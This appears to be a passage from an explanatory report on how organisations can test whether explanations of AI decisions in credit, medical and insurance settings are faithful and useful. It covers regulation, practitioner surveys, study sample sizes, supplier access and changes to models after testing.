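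In the EU, many medical devices need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, that assessment must also cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Before a diagnostic system is sold, an outside assessor would therefore examine whether doctors can interpret its output, whereas a lender assesses its own system.

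This part of the Act applies from August 2028, and its scope may still shrink. According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a data protection think tank, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited for AI in regulated products, and under what conditions.

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether a product needs regulatory review. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however good its explanations are.

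This gives developers a reason to provide explanations, but also to overstate how useful those explanations are. A developer could support its claim with a test of appropriate reliance. Doctors who accept most of the software's wrong recommendations are relying on it, even if it displays a reason for each one.

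## Practical obstacles to running an assessment

Many people who use explanation methods do not know how to check the quality of the explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, each of whom described a recent project that used such a method, and 15 (44.1%) had not known how to do this. The table shows how respondents had checked whether the explanations were correct, and they could choose more than one answer.

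| Check | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| None, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| None, and they were unsure whether the explanations were correct | 8.8% |

Eight people (23.5%, the last two rows combined) either assumed that the explanations were faithful or never found out. The most common check is also weak on its own, because the hypothetical lender's false letter about low savings could pass it.

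The sample is small, with 70.6% of respondents from universities and only 17.6% from industry, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

They also had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study. The sample left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The language model recorded only what the papers claimed, not whether the tests were any good. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22.

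Earlier interviews help explain why user studies are rare. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations and found that explanations mostly helped engineers check their own models and seldom reached the people the models affected. An organisation that shows explanations only to its own staff has little reason to test them on customers. For example, at lenders that used one company's credit risk software, analysts reviewed SHAP values before launch to check whether the model relied on the features a person would. Loan officers could see the explanations, but borrowers could not.

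More recent interviews suggest that customers are still a difficult audience for explanations. Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024). Data scientists used SHAP and LIME for technical colleagues but had no standard method for end users, and ten of the 14 practitioners found it hard to communicate with people without a technical background. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about the EU's AI Act for *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025). Both teams recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so their interviews are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

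### No agreed thresholds

Seven of the 14 practitioners complained that explainability has no standard approaches, so teams must decide case by case. The experts on the AI Act had a similar complaint about the law. One told Dhaini and colleagues that it "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Several feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations just to comply.

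Official bodies disagree on what explainability is. According to a paper for financial supervisors by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD wants the people affected to understand how the system reached an outcome. A chart of SHAP values could meet the first definition but not the second.

Without a threshold, a team can treat almost any result as a success. The best remedy at present is for each organisation to set its own thresholds before testing and give reasons for them. But this makes organisations hard to compare. If one lender requires 70% of test applicants to name a change that would lead to approval, and a competitor requires 90%, both can announce that their letters passed. If each lender also published its threshold and result, outsiders could see the difference.

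### Too many metrics and settings

A team that wants to measure faithfulness has to choose a metric, a reference and a way to remove features, and these choices can change the result. Suppose the invented lender's developers have four metrics, three references and two ways to remove a feature, which makes 24 possible tests. If each test had a 5% chance of passing a worthless explanation, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass it is

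$$1-0.95^{24}\approx71\%$$

Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer who runs all 24 and reports the best result will still make the explanation look better than it is.

People choose explanation methods more often for convenience than for the evidence behind them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. About a quarter had not known how to set its parameters.

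Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking whether a metric predicts how well people do a specific task. The lender could write eight versions of its letter, some with deliberate errors, and measure how many test applicants can name a change that works after reading each one. If a metric ranks the versions in nearly the same order as the test results do, the lender has a reason to use it for screening later drafts. Otherwise, the lender can drop the metric, even if it is widely used.

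This approach still requires one study with people, and the study's result may not hold for a different task or audience. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue for the approach but do not test it, and they accept that such metrics cannot fully replace tests with people.

A readable model avoids most of the problem because it needs no separate explanation. Nine other survey respondents had used only readable models. None reported using a quantitative metric, and three had run a user study.

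### How many experts a study needs

Suppose a bank's specialists catch 60% of a model's errors when they see only its output, and the bank wants to know whether explanations raise this to 70%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If each specialist judges one case in which the model is wrong, the number of people needed in each group is

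$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx356$$

where *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.70 and *p̄* is their average, 0.65. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. The study needs a group with explanations and a group without them, so 712 specialists in total. Few banks could spare that many underwriters, and few hospitals employ that many radiologists.

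A smaller study can detect only a larger improvement. With 82 people per group, the bank could reliably detect a rise from 60% to 80%, but explanations seldom help that much. In the analysis by Haag described earlier, adding explanations to predictions improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,940 people per group.

Outside experts are also hard to recruit. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people and only eight agreed to an interview, a much smaller commitment than a day of reviewing files. Staff who could run a study are scarce too. Three of those eight said that organisations often lack the technical skills to use explanation tools properly. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine AI practitioners and researchers about judging AI-written explanations, and three had never needed to evaluate one directly.

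### Studies that need fewer experts

The bank can use repeated measures, in which each participant judges many cases. This does not reduce the number of participants as much as it might seem to, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A sceptical officer overrules the model often and a trusting one seldom does. If each officer judges *m* of the model's errors, and the correlation between any two of those decisions is *ρ*, the study needs more decisions by a factor of

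$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 errors per officer and an invented correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,032 decisions instead of 356, which takes 52 officers.

The bank could also have the same officers work both with and without explanations, which would largely cancel out differences between sceptical and trusting officers. The table compares the designs, assuming that each file takes five minutes and that, in the last two rows, the model is wrong on one file in five.

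| Design (invented figures) | Officers needed | Files per officer | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one error per officer | 712 | 1 | 59 |
| Two groups, 20 errors per officer | 104 | 100 | 867 |
| Same officers with and without explanations, 10 errors each way | About 32 | 100 | 267 |

Repeated measures need fewer people but take more of each person's time. If the model were wrong on only one file in twenty, as it might be in practice, each officer would have to read 400 files to see 20 errors, which would take 33 hours.

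The last design needs the fewest officers but is the easiest to get wrong, because officers may improve with practice or get tired. The bank can balance these effects between the conditions by having half the officers start with explanations and half without, but those who start with explanations may still apply what they learned to later files without them. A study of 32 officers from one bank is also weaker evidence about officers elsewhere than a study of 712.

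Another approach is to test in stages, so that experts see only explanations that have passed cheaper tests. The lender could run the computed tests first, then ask ten people to read the letter and explain it in their own words. If 15% of readers would misread the letter in a particular way, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the ten will do so. However, a test with ten people cannot show that decisions improve, and testing with laypeople first may rule out an explanation that experts would have used well.

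The lender could also check the main study's results halfway through and stop if they are already clear. It would then need a stricter significance level, because testing at 5% both halfway and at the end raises the chance of a false alarm to about 8%.

In a limited pilot, the organisation uses the system on a small share of real cases, under supervision. The invented lender could send its new letter to one refused applicant in twenty, about 250 people a year, and phone them to find out what they understood. Unlike volunteers, these people have a real stake in the decision. But some of them may act on a bad explanation before anyone notices, so the letter should pass the computed tests first, and a loan officer should review each refusal. A pilot of this size is also likely to miss a rare fault. If one letter in 1,000 contains a particular error, there is a 78% chance that none of the 250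 letters will have it.

Some of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out ways of complying under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already runs two programmes, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on them for examples of good and poor practice. A sandbox can help a firm find out what its regulator expects, but the firm still has to find participants for its assessment.

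### When a supplier owns the model

A lender that buys its model may be unable to test the explanations properly. Most of the computed tests require submitting chosen inputs and seeing the resulting scores. A supplier can limit the number of queries, return a decision without a score, or forbid such testing in its contract.

Many financial firms depend on suppliers for important systems. About 100 firms completed the survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England conducted with the FCA. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the firms, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权*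 (2026). The figures are self-reported, and because they cover AI systems of all kinds, the share for credit models may differ.

A supplier may honestly assure a lender that its explanations are adequate, but if it tested them on data scientists, the result does not show that they are adequate for refused applicants.

The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it could ask for a test copy of a fixed version, notice of every update and enough queries for the tests it plans. The number of queries varies greatly between tests. Checking one counterfactual takes one query, so checking 10,000 letters would cost £100 at a hypothetical price of a penny per query. A deletion test that removes each of 20 features from 1,000 refusals, with 100 replacement values each time, takes two million queries and would cost £20,000. A lender with little access or money should therefore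 check the counterfactuals first.

If the supplier wants to protect its secrets, an independent assessor could run the tests under a confidentiality agreement, but the lender would then have to trust the assessor's report without seeing the evidence. If the supplier refuses any access, the lender can buy or build a simpler model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that recommends considering simpler models when the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model are too limited.

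### When nobody is clearly responsible

Several organisations may contribute to a single explanation. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe AI-assisted decisions as the result of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions. They argue that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs.

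Suppose a credit bureau supplies the invented lender's payment data, one software company supplies the model, another writes the letters, and the lender sets the cut-off. Each of the four tests its own part and finds it correct in 95% of cases. If the errors are independent, all four parts are correct in only

$$0.95^4\approx81\%$$

of letters. Everybody has passed their own test, yet nearly one letter in five contains an error, and nobody had the job of testing the finished letter.

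The lender should therefore have one person assess the complete letter, with the authority to stop the release. That person also needs records from every supplier. Jankov and Piernot observe that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing that led to a particular result. The lender can check its records before release by asking a colleague to reconstruct 50 randomly chosen test refusals from the logs alone. Any refusal the colleague cannot reconstruct points to a gap in the records.

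### Explanations that must stay partly secret

Nine of the 14 practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed saw a trade-off between explanations and security or privacy. One gave the example of software that detects fraudulent car insurance claims, where explaining in detail why a claim looks suspicious could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. The same practitioner accepted that customers might still need some explanation, partly for legal reasons.

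Disclosure can also help some honest people more than others. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 participants from technology, design, law and policy. They discussed software that explains why it rejected someone's application to rent a flat. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use the explanations to improve later applications, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected.

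The workshop report suggests that if explanations lead people to game a system, the model may be relying on unfair or unimportant attributes. This is a useful warning for a lender, but it applies less well to fraud detection, where a sign can be informative because fraudsters do not know about it. For example, many false claims might come from the same few phone numbers, but fraudsters would stop using those numbers as soon as the insurer disclosed the pattern.

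An insurer can explain a flagged claim in more detail to some people than to others. Suppose its software flags a claim because the repair invoice is dated before the accident and because of several fraud indicators that the insurer keeps secret. The insurer could tell the claimant about the dates, which would let an honest person correct a typing error. Its investigators would see every reason for the flag, and a regulator could also inspect the method. Because the claimant can't challenge the secret indicators, somebody independent has to check them on the claimant's behalf.

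Secrecy also affects the assessment, because each version of the explanation needs a separate test with its own audience. If the insurer tests the investigators' version but sends claimants a shorter one, the test doesn't measure what claimants understand. The insurer should also have staff read the short version and then submit false claims, as the hypothetical lender did with doctored applications.

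### Models, users and data that change after the test

A supplier can update or replace a hosted model after the buyer has tested it. Jankov and Piernot warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

The lender could detect such changes by keeping 1,000 past applications with their explanations and running them again after every update. It could decide beforehand to test the letters on people again if the main reason changes in more than 20 of them. Rerunning the applications takes little effort, but they gradually become less typical of current ones, so the lender has to replace some each year.

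Rerunning the model does not detect changes in its users. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop expected doctors and nurses to distrust a new tool at first, then gradually make it part of their daily judgments. An update can then make staff and system perform worse together, even if the new version is more accurate, because it no longer behaves as staff expect. For example, the lender's officers might have learned to overrule the model on self-employed applicants. If an update fixes that weakness, officers who keep overruling the model will introduce new errors. The lender should tell its officers what has changed and repeat a small test of their reliance after each major update.

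Explanations can also change the data. The workshop participants gave the example of a model that rates a patient as high-risk and an explanation that attributes much of the risk to weight. The patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which the model does not measure, so the model now underestimates the risk. If doctors routinely respond to the explanation by recommending weight loss, the model will become less accurate for many patients. A hospital can check for this by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for patients who acted on an explanation.

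Some organisations already monitor their data but cannot tell which changes matter. In the 2020 interviews, a data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that the team could calculate how much each feature was drifting, but also wanted to know which of those features strongly affected the model. The lender could rank features by drift and by average SHAP value, then investigate those near the top of both lists.

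None of this helps an applicant who has already acted on an explanation, like the one who kept a clean payment record for a year and was refused again because the lender had retrained its model. The lender could promise to honour its counterfactuals for twelve months and lend to anyone who makes the stated change if everything else stays the same. It would then have to approve some people whom the new model scores as too risky. If it is unwilling to do that, it should tell applicants in the letter that the criteria may change before they apply again.
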